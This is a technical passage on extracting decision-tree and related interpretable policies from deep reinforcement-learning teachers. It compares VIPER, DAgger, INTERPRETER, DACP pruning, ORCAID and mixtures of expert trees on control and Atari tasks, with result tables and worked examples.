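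### VIPER's trees against DAgger's

The best-known evidence for weighting is Bastani and colleagues' comparison on Atari Pong. They extracted trees with depth limits from 4 to 16, with Q-gap weights (VIPER) and without (DAgger), and recorded the smallest tree that reached each level of return:

| Return | VIPER, nodes | DAgger, nodes | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31 | 127 | 4 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 | 27 |
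| 21 | 769 | 7,967 | 10 |

VIPER's 127-node tree had a return of at least 20, which no DAgger tree of that size reached. The smaller trees were also faster to verify. Computing how far the inputs can shift before the action changes took under 3 seconds per state for VIPER's 769-node tree and 36 to 40 seconds for DAgger's 7,967-node tree.

Bastani and colleagues think VIPER's trees are probably smaller because it prioritises critical states. The teacher was a deep Q-network with a perfect score, so the weights came from real Q-value estimates, and the difference in tree size is too large to dismiss. But the comparison covers only one game and one teacher, and the paper doesn't report how much the results vary across repeated extractions.

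Resampling itself may account for part of the difference in tree size. When depth is the only limit set, CART stops splitting a group early only if all its states have the same action. A resample contains fewer distinct states, so CART can reach that point sooner, and even a resample that ignored the Q-gaps might give a smaller tree. Comparing VIPER with uniform resampling would show how much of the reduction comes from the weights.

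### A comparison that found no difference

The INTERPRETER experiments included the same comparison on the standard version of Atari Pong. Weighted and unweighted trees with the same number of nodes performed similarly on average. The two methods also reduced the weighted training loss by similar amounts on classic control tasks. The paper says that its Pong result contradicts Bastani and colleagues' claim and proposes three possible explanations.

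**Poor Q-values.** INTERPRETER's Atari teachers were PPO networks, so the weights in Pong came from log probabilities, using the formula that subtracts the lowest value from the mean. Some classic control teachers had real Q-values, but they were the deep Q-networks that had not converged. The experiment therefore never included weights from a well-trained Q-network. This is a good reason to doubt that the experiment contradicts the VIPER result, though it doesn't prove that better Q-values would have helped.

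INTERPRETER's trees can test the difference between two features, such as the paddle's height minus the ball's. This may explain why weighting did not help them, because weighting has little left to improve if the trees already make few errors. The explanation is untested, since the paper did not compare weighted and unweighted trees limited to single-feature tests. Weighting also failed to help the single-feature trees in the Dpic paper's control tasks, so it can fail to help even without tests on feature differences.

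INTERPRETER limits the number of leaves, while Bastani and colleagues limited depth. With a leaf limit, scikit-learn makes the most useful split next, wherever it is in the tree. With a depth limit, CART also makes splits of little value as long as they are not too deep. The difference seems to matter a great deal. In the Dpic paper's Pong experiment, VIPER reached a perfect return with a size limit of 80, while Bastani and colleagues needed 769 nodes on the same version of the game. Even if the limit of 80 counted only leaves, the tree had at most 159 nodes. Much of a depth-limited tree may therefore be unnecessary, and DAgger's trees might shrink even more than VIPER's under a leaf limit.

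INTERPRETER also gives the weights directly to CART and does not resample. If resampling caused part of VIPER's reduction in tree size, INTERPRETER would lack that part of the reduction.

### Newer comparisons

In a 2025 study from the group behind INTERPRETER, Kohler and colleagues found that Q-DAgger outperformed DAgger on four Atari games, so INTERPRETER's result on Pong does not settle whether the weights help, even on Atari.

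Garrido-Merchán's experiments were designed to test logic programs, but they provide another comparison of weighted and unweighted trees. His "VIPER" trees differ from his "CART" trees only in resampling by the logit margin. He reports that his logic programs trailed the CART trees by 78.5 points on cart-pole and 15.0 on Acrobot, and the VIPER trees by 76.2 and 14.0, so weighting made almost no difference.

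He also used DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. With features that describe where objects are relative to the agent, the average return was 0.968 without weights and 0.969 with them, and the median tree had 17 leaves without weights and 14 with them. With absolute grid coordinates, the trees were much larger, and the average return was 0.612 without weights and 0.505 with them. These results come from fifteen teachers per task, more than most studies use, but they are evidence about the logit margin, not about Q-gaps.

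The choice of Q-values can also matter when several agents act together. *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025) found that, in both environments in its main comparison, resampling by Q-values for the whole team gave better results than resampling separately for each agent.

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) uses another kind of student, which divides the state space into regions and has a linear policy fitted in each. The teachers have continuous actions and a critic, a network that estimates the Q-value of any action given as input. The method applies the critic to the student's own action and adds new regions where the estimated Q-value is lowest. The alternative places new regions at random.

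| Task | Regions, critic | Regions, random | Return, critic | Return, random | Return, teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain car | 5.8 | 14.4 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 93.7 |
| Lunar lander | 55.9 | 152.0 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 161.8 |
| Two-legged walker | 116.7 | 363.8 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 313.0 |

These are averages over 20 runs. Using the critic produced far fewer regions than random placement, with a similar return on the first two tasks and a higher one on the walker. But Deproost and colleagues did not compare the two methods at equal numbers of regions, so random placement might also have performed as well with fewer. A low Q-value also does not necessarily mean that the student loses much by its choice of action. For example, a lander that will crash whatever it does has a low Q-value, and a new region there cannot save it. Subtracting the student's Q-value from the teacher's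 would direct new regions to states where a better action exists.

For a single-agent tree, a fair test of weighting takes little extra time once the states and labels exist, because refitting CART is fast compared with running the simulator. One can fit three trees with the same leaf limit and compare their returns in new rollouts: one on the unweighted data, one on a uniform resample and one on a resample weighted by Q-gap. If the two resampled trees do equally well, weighting by Q-gap has not improved the return. If the Q-gap tree does better, the full loop is worth running with and without weights, since each version will collect different states.

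## Choosing the features and fitting the tree

A tree can test only the features in its training table, so choosing the features comes before choosing the tree's size or shape.

### From pixels to named quantities

Bastani and colleagues' Atari Pong teacher takes images as input, but their tree tests the ball's position and velocity, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk of the player's paddle (jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes). A tree that took images as input would have to test single pixels, and a test such as "pixel 4,031 is darker than 0.5" means very little to a reader.

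The opponent's paddle is not on that list, which matters because a policy can play Atari Pong well by following the opponent instead of the ball. Their heights are 99.9% correlated, according to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*. Policies with this habit play worse in a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball. INTERPRETER's Pong program uses the opponent's height in one of its six tests, and replacing it with the ball's height prevented the drop without retraining.

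VIPER's tree had no feature for the opponent, so it could not learn to rely on the opponent's position. This is an advantage if the tree will replace the network, but a drawback if the tree is supposed to describe the network, because a tree without that feature cannot show whether the network relies on the opponent's position.

For other Atari games, both INTERPRETER and the later comparison by Kohler and colleagues use OCAtari, a tool that reads the coordinates of on-screen objects from the console's memory. A list of objects can leave out something important. In Seaquest, a submarine game, a tree cannot react to low oxygen unless the list includes the oxygen bar. In Ms. Pac-Man, an object detector may treat the walls as background, although navigating the maze requires knowing where they are.

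One can check for a missing feature by looking in the training table for rows with the same features but different teacher actions. Suppose 100 rows have identical features, and the teacher goes left in 70 of them and right in 30. Any tree that uses only these features gets at least 30 of the rows wrong. Exact matches are rare with continuous features, so one has to compare close neighbours, and some of those will have different actions only because they lie on opposite sides of a real decision boundary.

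Object lists also contain many features that never change, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles in Pong or the ladders in Kangaroo. INTERPRETER removes these before extraction, which reduces Seaquest from 172 features to 54 but leaves all 16 in Tennis. CART cannot split on a constant, so the tree could not have used these features. Removing them mainly saves memory when INTERPRETER later combines features.

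### Relative and absolute positions

The DoorKey trees of Garrido-Merchán, some with absolute coordinates and some with positions relative to the agent, also show how well each kind of feature carries over to new grids. He extracted every tree on an 8×8 grid and then ran it on two other grid sizes without refitting:

| Policy | Median leaves | Return, 6×6 | Return, 8×8 | Return, 16×16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
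| Teacher | – | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 |
| CART, relative features | 17 | 0.948 | 0.968 | 0.968 |
| VIPER, relative features | 14 | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 |
| CART, coordinates | 359 | 0 | 0.612 | 0 |
| VIPER, coordinates | 387 | 0 | 0.505 | 0 |

A test such as "agent's column ≥ 5" means something different on a larger grid, so the coordinate trees fail completely there. They are also more than 20 times as large as the relative trees, because they have to list positions one by one. The teacher works on all three grid sizes, so the relative trees describe its behaviour better and are better replacements for it.

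But good features can hide complexity. The vocabulary of Garrido-Merchán's logic program includes a predicate that searches the grid and returns the next move along a shortest path to an object. The program has about nine short clauses, but anyone checking it also has to trust the search.

### Limits on size

A depth limit restricts how many tests a reader has to follow to get one action, while a leaf or node limit restricts the size of the whole tree. A tree of depth 10 can have 1,024 leaves, and a tree with 20 leaves can have a path of 19 tests. Kohler and colleagues estimate both kinds of reading effort without human readers by rewriting each policy as plain step-by-step code, then measuring how long it takes to compute one action and how many bytes the whole policy takes up.

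VIPER's trees range from 3 nodes for cart-pole to 9,757 for half-cheetah, and some of the smaller ones have the same number of nodes as a complete tree. The tree for the simplified Pong game has 31 nodes, like a complete tree of depth four, and the smallest VIPER tree with a return of 20 in Atari Pong has 127, like a complete tree of depth six. This suggests that CART split every branch until it reached the depth limit, whether or not the extra tests were useful. A leaf limit is therefore usually better when people will read the whole tree.

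A minimum leaf size can remove the most important leaf in the tree. In the worked example, a minimum of three records ruled out the split on y. Raising the minimum in small steps and checking the return each time is safer than starting with a large value.

### Pruning

Instead of limiting growth, one can grow a large tree and then prune it. The timing matters because the tree's actions determine the next round's data. When the tree is pruned in every round, the small tree chooses the actions, and the teacher labels the states where it makes mistakes. A tree pruned only at the end may reach states that no earlier tree visited. Another round of rollouts and relabelling after pruning would add those states to the training data.

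Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, studied pruning after extraction. They first extracted trees with up to 1,024 leaves from ready-made networks. These are the returns before any pruning:

| Task | Tree | Teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acrobot | −86 ± 44 | −84 ± 25 |
| Cart-pole | 488 ± 59 | 500 ± 0 |
| Half-cheetah | 5,023 ± 356 | 8,898 ± 124 |
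| Lunar lander | 233 ± 58 | 149 ± 34 |
| Lunar lander, continuous actions | 236 ± 96 | 262 ± 64 |
| Mountain car | −102 ± 11 | −101 ± 10 |
| Mountain car, continuous actions | 94 ± 2 | 94 ± 2 |
| Pendulum | −207 ± 212 | −174 ± 107 |
| Swimmer | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| Two-legged walker | 1,815 ± 1,061 | 3,917 ± 401 |

The trees' returns are close to their teachers' except on half-cheetah and the walker, where they are about half. On lunar lander with discrete actions, the tree does much better than its teacher. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the teacher was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalises better. Another possible explanation is that the teacher sampled its actions during the test, while a tree always takes the same action in a given state.

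They then compared three ways of pruning. One cuts the tree at a smaller depth. Another turns a node into a leaf once nearly all its training rows have the same action. The third, Decision-tree Adaptive Constrained Pruning (DACP), runs the tree, counts how often each node is used, removes the least-used nodes and measures the return again. After every step, all three merge neighbouring leaves that have the same action.

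Low use is a risky reason to remove a node, because a branch that prevents a crash may come into use only once in many rollouts. DACP therefore undoes any cut that lowers the return too much. Let R₀ be the original tree's return and R the return after the last accepted cut. The user chooses a tolerance δ and a stability factor φ, and the next tree must achieve at least

min( max(R − δ|R₀|, R₀ − (1 − φ)|R₀|), R₀ − δ|R₀| )

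If R₀ = 200, δ = 0.05 and φ = 0.8, each cut may lose 10 points, and the return may never fall below 160. If a cut leaves the return at 192, the next tree must return at least 182. If it returns exactly 182, the one after that must return only 172. Small losses can therefore total as much as 40 points. Because of the outer minimum, if a lucky cut raises the return to 230, the next tree must return only 190, not 220. DACP removes nodes in batches to save rollouts, and when a batch fails the test, it splits the batch in half and tries each half separately.

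In most tasks the return fell slowly at first and then dropped sharply beyond a certain point, and DACP generally did best. On lunar lander with continuous actions, a selection of its steps looks like this:

| Leaves | Return |
| --- | --- |
| 1,024 | 236.5 ± 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 ± 125.5 |
| 116 | 137.9 ± 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 ± 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 ± 130.5 |

The tree with 32 leaves is far easier to read than the original and its return is only 13% lower. But the tree with 116 leaves has a lower return than the one with 32, so stopping at the first drop in return would be a mistake. Returns also vary widely between rollouts. An average over ten rollouts would have a standard error of roughly 30 to 50 points here, enough to make DACP accept harmful cuts and reject harmless ones.

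For a descriptive tree, one would accept or reject each cut according to fidelity on the teacher's states instead of return.

### Continuous actions

An action in Half-cheetah consists of six continuous torques rather than a choice from a short list. A **regression tree** can output these torques because its leaves store numbers. CART picks the split that most reduces the squared difference between the teacher's actions and the average action on each side. Each leaf outputs the average of the teacher's actions for the training states that reach it.

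Averaging can go wrong when a leaf contains two different strategies. Suppose a mountain-car teacher accelerates fully left (−1) in half of a leaf's rows and fully right (+1) in the other half. The leaf outputs their average, 0, so the car does not accelerate, which the teacher never chose in those rows. A classification tree would at least pick one of the teacher's two actions.

Constant leaves also turn a smooth response into steps. If the teacher's torque rises steadily from −2 to 2 as one feature changes, a tree needs 20 leaves to stay within 0.1 of it. A **linear leaf** stores a formula instead of a constant, such as torque = 4 × feature − 2, so one is enough to cover the whole range. The tree is much shorter, but the reader has to do a calculation at the end of each path.

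Bastani and colleagues used linear leaves for a version of cart-pole with continuously variable force. Their tree has one single-feature test and two formulas, and it got the full return of 200. They wanted to prove that the pole settles upright, which is a stronger requirement than not falling over. Their earlier tree always pushed left or right with full force and was not stable, despite its perfect return. With linear leaves, the states around the upright position all lie in one leaf, so the proof could treat the tree as a single formula there. The proof covers every starting state in which all four features are within 0.03 of zero, and it uses a close approximation of the equations of motion.

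### Why diagonal boundaries need so many leaves

The trees described so far use axis-aligned splits, which compare a single feature with a threshold. These splits work poorly when the teacher's action depends on how two features compare.

Suppose a Pong teacher moves its paddle up whenever the ball is higher than the paddle, and both heights vary evenly between 0 and 1. With the paddle's height on the horizontal axis and the ball's height on the vertical axis, the boundary between the two actions is a diagonal line. An axis-aligned test can only split this chart along a vertical or horizontal line. The tree can approximate the diagonal with a staircase by dividing the chart into vertical strips and giving each strip its own threshold for the ball's height. It chooses the wrong action in the small triangles between the staircase and the diagonal.

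With n strips of equal width, the tree has 2n leaves. Each strip contains two triangles with sides of 1/(2n), so the total area of the errors is 1/(4n):

| Strips | Leaves | States with the wrong action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 10 | 5% |
| 25 | 50 | 1% |
| 250 | 500 | 0.1% |

An **oblique split** tests a combination of features. A two-leaf tree that tests "ball's height − paddle's height > 0" copies this teacher exactly.

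The staircase needs many more leaves when the boundary depends on more features. With three features, dividing two of them into 25 intervals each makes 625 columns. Each column has its own threshold for the third feature, which splits it into two leaves, for a total of 1,250. Garrido-Merchán proves a general version of this result for rules whose thresholds lie on a grid. With B intervals per feature and d features, the error on an oblique boundary shrinks no faster than 1/B, and the number of grid cells that the boundary crosses grows like B to the power d − 1. His numerical check with two, three and four features found exponents of 1.0, 2.0 and 2.9. A tree can ignore features that don't affect the boundary, so its d is the number of features in the teacher's combination.

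A staircase approximation of the teacher's decision boundary often reduces fidelity more than return. The teacher's two best actions tend to have similar Q-values near the boundary, so choosing the wrong one there may lower the return only slightly. This may partly explain why small axis-aligned trees do well on cart-pole.

### INTERPRETER's difference features

INTERPRETER gets oblique splits from ordinary CART by adding the difference between every pair of features to the training data as a new feature. Many useful quantities in games are differences of this kind. For example, an object's current position minus its previous position shows how fast it is moving.

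The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. Seaquest's 172 features form 14,706 pairs. At INTERPRETER's settings of ten rounds with 10,000 states each, the differences alone take up about 5.9 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The 54 features that remain after masking form 1,431 pairs, which need about 0.6 gigabytes. Without masking, extraction ran out of memory on the games with the most features. The experimenters recorded those failures as random play, so part of the reported benefit of masking comes from allowing the program to finish.

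The final Python program merges branches that lead to the same action. The results vary by type of task:

- On classic control tasks, programs with as few as 16 nodes did better than their teachers when those were PPO networks.
- With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat the teacher on six of eight Atari games. The paper calls the scores on the other two comparable, but also reports that no program matched the teacher on Tennis. Dividing Tennis between two programs, one for each side of the net, worked better, much as a mixture of trees does.
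- Among the simulated robots, the programs matched the teacher on half-cheetah and swimmer and failed on the walker and on hopper, a one-legged robot.

On Atari, axis-aligned trees of the same sizes performed far worse than the teachers. VIPER's axis-aligned trees matched a teacher in Pong, but their features included velocities. OCAtari supplies only positions at the current and previous steps, so one axis-aligned test cannot detect movement. Difference features may therefore help partly because they give the tree velocities, which a designer could add directly.

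The half-cheetah result is hard to reconcile with other work. Ringer and Tokic cite INTERPRETER's extraction method and used a teacher trained with the same algorithm, but their tree, with up to 1,024 leaves, got only 56% of the teacher's return. They describe fitting an ordinary scikit-learn tree, so they may have left out the difference features. If so, the gap is evidence that those features help a lot. VIPER's half-cheetah tree kept 96% of its teacher's return, but that teacher got less than half the return of Ringer and Tokic's, and a policy that runs more slowly may be easier to copy.

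### What difference features cost the reader

The INTERPRETER paper argues that differences between features remain easy to understand because they represent distances. Many do, but CART considers every pair of features, including pairs whose difference is meaningless. For example, one test in the published Seaquest program subtracts a submarine's previous horizontal position from a shark's current height.

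A tree with perfect fidelity can be harder to read than the policy it copies. In one farming example, the teacher was a human expert's policy for maize, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser at 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The extracted program chose the same amounts as the expert every time, but it tests quantities such as nitrogen minus the number of days since planting, and nitrogen minus biomass, which are harder to understand than three dates.

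Difference features also allow only weights of 1 and −1. If a cart-pole teacher pushes right when the pole's angle plus half its angular velocity is positive, no difference feature matches that boundary, and the tree must again approximate it with a staircase of splits. Rescaling the features changes which boundaries a difference can represent.

However, the programs are easy to edit. Seaquest's reward does not encourage agents to bring rescued divers to the surface, and neither the network nor the extracted program did so reliably. The researchers added one rule at the top of the program that makes the submarine go up when it has a diver. The program then saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%.

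In a survey of 19 machine-learning practitioners, INTERPRETER's Pong program got higher ratings for explainability, interpretability and trust than policies from three other methods. None of those policies was an ordinary decision tree. Participants were told they did not need to read the policies carefully, and they were not asked to predict any actions, so the ratings reflect first impressions.

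### ORCAID's oblique trees with linear leaves

*ORCAID* combines oblique splits with linear leaves, for teachers with continuous actions. Its splits can give any weight to any number of continuous features, so it cannot list every possible test as INTERPRETER does. It searches for each split as follows:

1. Compress the features into a smaller number of combined ones with principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
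2. Pick a few states at random, draw the plane that passes through them, and fit a linear formula to the teacher's actions on each side. Do this for many planes and keep the one with the lowest squared error.
3. If the error is still too high, improve the plane with differential evolution, a search method that repeatedly mutates and recombines candidate solutions.
4. Convert the plane back into a test on the original features.

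In each leaf, ORCAID drops the features that barely affect the formula. It then merges leaves that share a boundary if one formula fits both nearly as well as two did. These steps reduced a mountain-car tree to two rules with no loss of return. One rule applies when any of three conditions holds, and the other applies when none does.

The evaluation compared ORCAID with regression trees that have constant leaves and with Cubist, an older program that produces rules with axis-aligned conditions and linear formulas. All three used DAgger. The table shows each student's return as a percentage of the teacher's, followed by the paper's measure of size:

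| Task | ORCAID | Constant leaves | Cubist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mountain car | 98%, size 24 | 99%, size 185 | 97%, size 49 |
| Pendulum | 92%, size 59 | 93%, size 1,625 | 95%, size 250 |
| Lunar lander | 90%, size 316 | 39%, size 4,099 | 88%, size 1,161 |
| Double pendulum on a cart | 103%, size 146 | 5%, size 4,147 | 69%, size 1,595 |
| Swimmer | 90%, size 62 | 95%, size 2,384 | 101%, size 2,761 |
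| Hopper | 89%, size 720 | 17%, size 4,238 | 86%, size 850 |
| Half-cheetah | 78%, size 3,215 | 47%, size 6,032 | 85%, size 7,500 |

Cubist has no oblique splits, yet its return is close to ORCAID's on most tasks, and both do far better than trees with constant leaves on lunar lander and hopper. So the linear formulas in the leaves probably account for most of the gain in return, while oblique splits and merging mainly make the policy smaller. The main exception is the double pendulum, which is very sensitive to small errors.

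The size measure exaggerates ORCAID's advantage over ordinary trees. For each constant leaf, it adds the number of features in the task to the number of tests on the leaf's path, although the leaf holds just one number per action. By this measure, a mountain-car tree with three tests and four leaves has a size of 16. The mountain-car tree with a size of 185 has about 27 leaves, or 53 nodes. ORCAID's model is still smaller, but by much less than a factor of eight. Its search is also slow, taking about 30 minutes on half-cheetah, compared with 15 seconds for the ordinary tree.

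ORCAID's pendulum policy has four rules built from three conditions and fits on half a page, while the ordinary tree takes more than 200 lines to print. One rule sets the torque to −4.94x − 4.66y + 6.07, where x and y give the position of the pendulum's tip. One of the conditions for that rule is −0.24y − 0.97v ≤ −0.60, where v is the angular velocity. Working out an action by hand therefore means computing several weighted sums, whereas the ordinary tree needs only a series of simple comparisons.

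Six language models, used in place of human readers, mostly rated ORCAID's rules higher than ordinary trees. Kohler and colleagues cite several user studies in which people found ordinary trees easier to understand than models built from equations, including oblique trees. Those studies did not cover ORCAID, and nobody has tested whether people can predict a policy's actions more accurately from four rules with formulas or from 200 lines of simple tests.

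## Mixtures of expert trees

A mixture of expert trees uses a **gate** to divide the state space among several trees. Each tree tests single features, and only the gate uses weighted sums of features, whereas ORCAID can put them at any internal node. *MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) replaced the single tree in VIPER with such a mixture, and a journal version with the same title (Vasić, Petrović and colleagues, 2022) extended the experiments. "Expert" here means one of the student's trees, not the teacher.

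### The gate and the trees

For a state x, the gate gives tree j the share

gⱼ(x) = exp(θⱼ · x) / Σ exp(θₖ · x), summing over all trees k

Here θⱼ is a list of weights, one for each feature plus a constant, and θⱼ · x is the weighted sum, or score. This formula, called the softmax function, turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1.

Each tree also gives a probability Pⱼ(a | x) for every action, which is the proportion of action a in the leaf that x reaches. The mixture's probability is the average over the trees, weighted by their shares:

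P(a | x) = Σ gⱼ(x) Pⱼ(a | x), summing over all trees j

The student takes the action with the highest probability. Suppose that in some cart-pole state the gate gives tree 1 a share of 0.55 and tree 2 a share of 0.45. Tree 1 gives "left" a probability of 0.6, and tree 2 gives it 0.05. The mixture's probability of "left" is 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.05, or about 0.35, so the student pushes right, even though the tree with the larger share gives "left" the higher probability.

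### Training the gate and the trees together

The gate can't divide up the states sensibly until the trees are good at different things, and the trees can't specialise until the gate has divided up the states. Vasić and colleagues alternate between the two, following a standard statistical method called expectation–maximisation. The link between them is the **responsibility** of tree j for record i, where xᵢ is the record's state and aᵢ the teacher's action:

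hᵢⱼ = gⱼ(xᵢ) Pⱼ(aᵢ | xᵢ) / Σ gₖ(xᵢ) Pₖ(aᵢ | xᵢ), summing over all trees k

For example, if the gate's shares for a record are 0.6 for tree 1 and 0.4 for tree 2, and the trees assign the teacher's action probabilities of 0.3 and 0.9 respectively, the products are 0.18 and 0.36. Dividing each by their sum gives responsibilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Tree 2 has the smaller share but gets more of the responsibility because it predicts the teacher's action better.

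```
1  set the gate's weights at random
2  repeat for a set number of passes:
3      for each tree j:
4          compute the responsibility h[i,j] for every record i
5          refit tree j, giving record i the weight h[i,j]
6      move the gate's weights one step towards the responsibilities
7  return the gate and the trees
```

Line 5 gives CART the responsibilities as direct weights, so in any node the proportion of action a becomes

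p(a) = (sum of hᵢⱼ over the node's records with action a) ÷ (sum of hᵢⱼ over all the node's records)

CART uses these proportions to compute the Gini impurity when it chooses a split, and they then become the leaf's action probabilities. Suppose a node holds two "left" records with responsibilities of 0.9 and 0.8 and one "right" record with 0.1. The weighted proportion of "left" is 1.7/1.8 = 0.94, and the impurity is 0.10. With plain counts, the proportion would be 0.67 and the impurity 0.44, so CART would have more reason to split the node. The "right" record has little effect on this tree because another tree has most of the responsibility for it.

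Line 6 takes a gradient step that increases Σ hᵢⱼ log gⱼ(xᵢ), summed over all records and trees, with the responsibilities held fixed. For tree j's weights, the gradient works out as

Σ (hᵢⱼ − gⱼ(xᵢ)) xᵢ, summing over all records i

In the record above, the difference in brackets is −0.27 for tree 1 and +0.27 for tree 2, so the step raises tree 2's score in similar states.

Deep trees can make the gate harder to train. If every tree fits every record perfectly, all the probabilities Pⱼ(aᵢ | xᵢ) are 1, so each responsibility equals the gate's share and the gradient is zero. The gate's boundaries then stay wherever the random start and the first few passes left them. The gate learns only from differences in how well the trees fit, so it has more to learn from when the trees are shallow. Standard expectation–maximisation guarantees that the fit to the data never gets worse from one pass to the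 next. Fitting the trees greedily with CART loses this guarantee, because CART does not maximise the quantity that the guarantee requires.

Within VIPER, the mixture changes only the line that fits the tree:

```
7  student[i] = MoËT(sample, number of trees, depth limit)
```

The rollouts, relabelling and resampling by Q-gap stay the same, but fitting the mixture takes far more computation than fitting VIPER's single tree. Vasić and colleagues used 40 rounds and allowed up to 50, 100 or 500 passes in each. With eight trees and 50 passes per round, that is 16,000 tree fits, compared with 40 for VIPER. Since CART already receives a weight for each record here, one could skip the resampling and instead multiply each responsibility by the Q-gap, both when fitting the trees and when updating the gate.

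### Using only the most probable tree

The hard version, MoËTh, takes its action only from the tree with the largest share. In the first example it pushes left, because tree 1 has a share of 0.55 and favours left.

Choosing a tree then doesn't require the softmax. All the shares in a state have the same denominator and the exponential function is increasing, so the tree with the largest score always has the largest share. With two trees, the gate becomes one oblique split, which chooses tree 1 when (θ₁ − θ₂) · x > 0. With more trees, each tree's region has flat sides, with at most one bordering each other tree's region.

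Vasić and colleagues expect the hard version to lose little, because training tends to give one tree nearly the whole share in each region. Their results only partly support this. On Acrobot, the soft mixtures beat the hard ones in both return and fidelity. On a classification dataset of German bank customers, the soft version was right in 68.7% of cases, the hard version in 63.8% and a single decision tree in 63.7%, so the soft version's advantage there came from blending the trees.

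### One line in place of a staircase

A small grid world illustrates the benefit of the gate. An agent starts in a random cell of an N × N grid, loses 0.1 reward for every move and has to leave through doors on the left or right side. The walls are placed so that the best policy is to go left from any cell below the grid's diagonal and right from any cell above it. The state is the agent's x and y coordinates, counted from the bottom left corner.

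With the best policy as teacher, MoËT learned a gate with the boundary 1.06x + 1.11y = 4 on the 5 × 5 grid, and two single-leaf trees, one that always outputs left and one that always outputs right. For the cell (1, 2), the sum is 1.06 + 2.22 = 3.28, which is below 4, so the agent goes left. For (3, 2), it is 5.40, so the agent goes right.

VIPER's trees have to approximate the diagonal with a staircase, which gets longer as the grid grows. Every policy in this table matches the teacher exactly:

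| Grid | VIPER, depth | VIPER, nodes | MoËT, nodes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 5 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 × 6 | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| 7 × 7 | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| 8 × 8 | 4 | 15 | 3 |
| 9 × 9 | 4 | 17 | 3 |
| 10 × 10 | 5 | 21 | 3 |

The three-node count treats the gate's inequality as a single test, although it contains three numbers. The example also suits MoËT perfectly, since one straight line solves it. If a designer noticed the pattern and added x + y as a feature, VIPER would need only three nodes too. MoËT's gate can learn the line without anyone noticing the pattern first.

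### Return and fidelity against VIPER

The 2019 paper compares MoËT with VIPER on cart-pole, Acrobot, mountain car, lunar lander and Atari Pong, and the journal version adds a pendulum that the controller must swing upright. The Pong teacher is the deep Q-network from the VIPER paper. The cart-pole teacher is a small policy-gradient network with eight hidden units, and the other teachers are variants of the deep Q-network.

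Vasić and colleagues first increased VIPER's depth limit until its results stopped improving, at depth 8 on cart-pole, 12 on mountain car, 15 on Acrobot, 20 on lunar lander and 30 on Pong. They trained at least five VIPER trees at each depth. They then trained mixtures with many combinations of tree count and depth, and kept the **Pareto front**, meaning the students that no other student beat on return and fidelity together. Finally, they ran the selected students again in new rollouts. They averaged each test over 100 rollouts, or 250 on cart-pole.

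The table follows the mixture with the highest return on each task from the first test to the second:

| Task | Teacher's return | Mixture | First test | Second test | Fidelity, first test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cart-pole | 200.0 | 2 trees, depth 0 | 200.0 | 200.0 | 99.8% |
| Acrobot | −68.6 | 16 trees, depth 0 | −68.7 | −70.7 | 90.7% |
| Mountain car | −105.3 | 6 trees, depth 1 (hard) | −96.8 | −99.8 | 91.2% |
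| Lunar lander | 190.9 | 7 trees, depth 0 (hard) | 261.9 | 248.0 | 54.7% |
| Pong | 21.0 | 16 trees, depth 21 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 89.6% |
| Pendulum | −158.1 | 2 trees, depth 12 (hard) | −120.3 | −177.0 | 97.9% |

(The paper does not specify whose states it uses to measure fidelity.)

VIPER also reached the maximum return on cart-pole and Pong, with lower fidelity. Its best cart-pole tree had a depth of 6 and a fidelity of 97%. On Acrobot, VIPER's trees had both lower return and lower fidelity.

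On mountain car the two methods perform similarly. Three of the 24 students on the front are VIPER trees. In the second test, the best mixture had a return of −97.9 and the best of the three VIPER trees had −98.2. That mixture has four trees with a depth limit of 5, so up to 252 nodes plus the gate. The VIPER tree has the same depth limit but at most 63 nodes, so for most purposes it would be the better choice.

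The largest difference in return is on lunar lander, where the best mixture scored over 260 and the best VIPER tree about 215. But the mixture chose the teacher's action only 54.7% of the time, so it is nearly useless as a description of the network. The teacher was also weak, since this task counts as solved at a return of 200. Ringer and Tokic's single tree likewise got a much higher return than its teacher, so beating a poor teacher on this task does not require a mixture.

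The mixtures with higher fidelity on lunar lander scored much lower in the second test. A hard mixture of eight trees with depth 17 fell from 229 to 181, and a soft mixture of six such trees fell from 231 to 180. On the pendulum, the best and worst of the five selected mixtures swapped places, with the return of the former worst rising from −170 to −130. Vasić and colleagues attribute this to large differences between evaluations of the same policy and call the pendulum results inconclusive.

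### How much the trees contribute

On cart-pole, Acrobot and lunar lander, the mixture with the highest return in the first test consists of single-leaf trees. These trees have no splits, so the gate alone determines the action.

The cart-pole mixture amounts to one rule:

```
push right if  2.18 × cart position + 7.22 × cart velocity
             + 20.64 × pole angle + 25.33 × pole angular velocity > −1
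otherwise push left
```

For Gymnasium's example starting state, with features of 0.012, −0.010, 0.023 and 0.015, the sum is 0.81, so the cart goes right. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, can represent this kind of rule exactly, without a mixture or trees. The rule's 99.8% fidelity is mainly evidence that this teacher's policy is almost linear.

The Acrobot mixture is the soft version with 16 single-leaf trees. It computes 16 weighted sums, passes them through a softmax, and uses the results as weights to average 16 fixed lists of action probabilities. This makes it a small neural network with one hidden layer, which is the kind of model that extraction was supposed to replace.

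On lunar lander, a mixture of six depth-3 trees did outperform the single-leaf mixture in the second test, with a return of 256.9 versus 248.0. This nine-point gap is small compared with the changes between the two tests.

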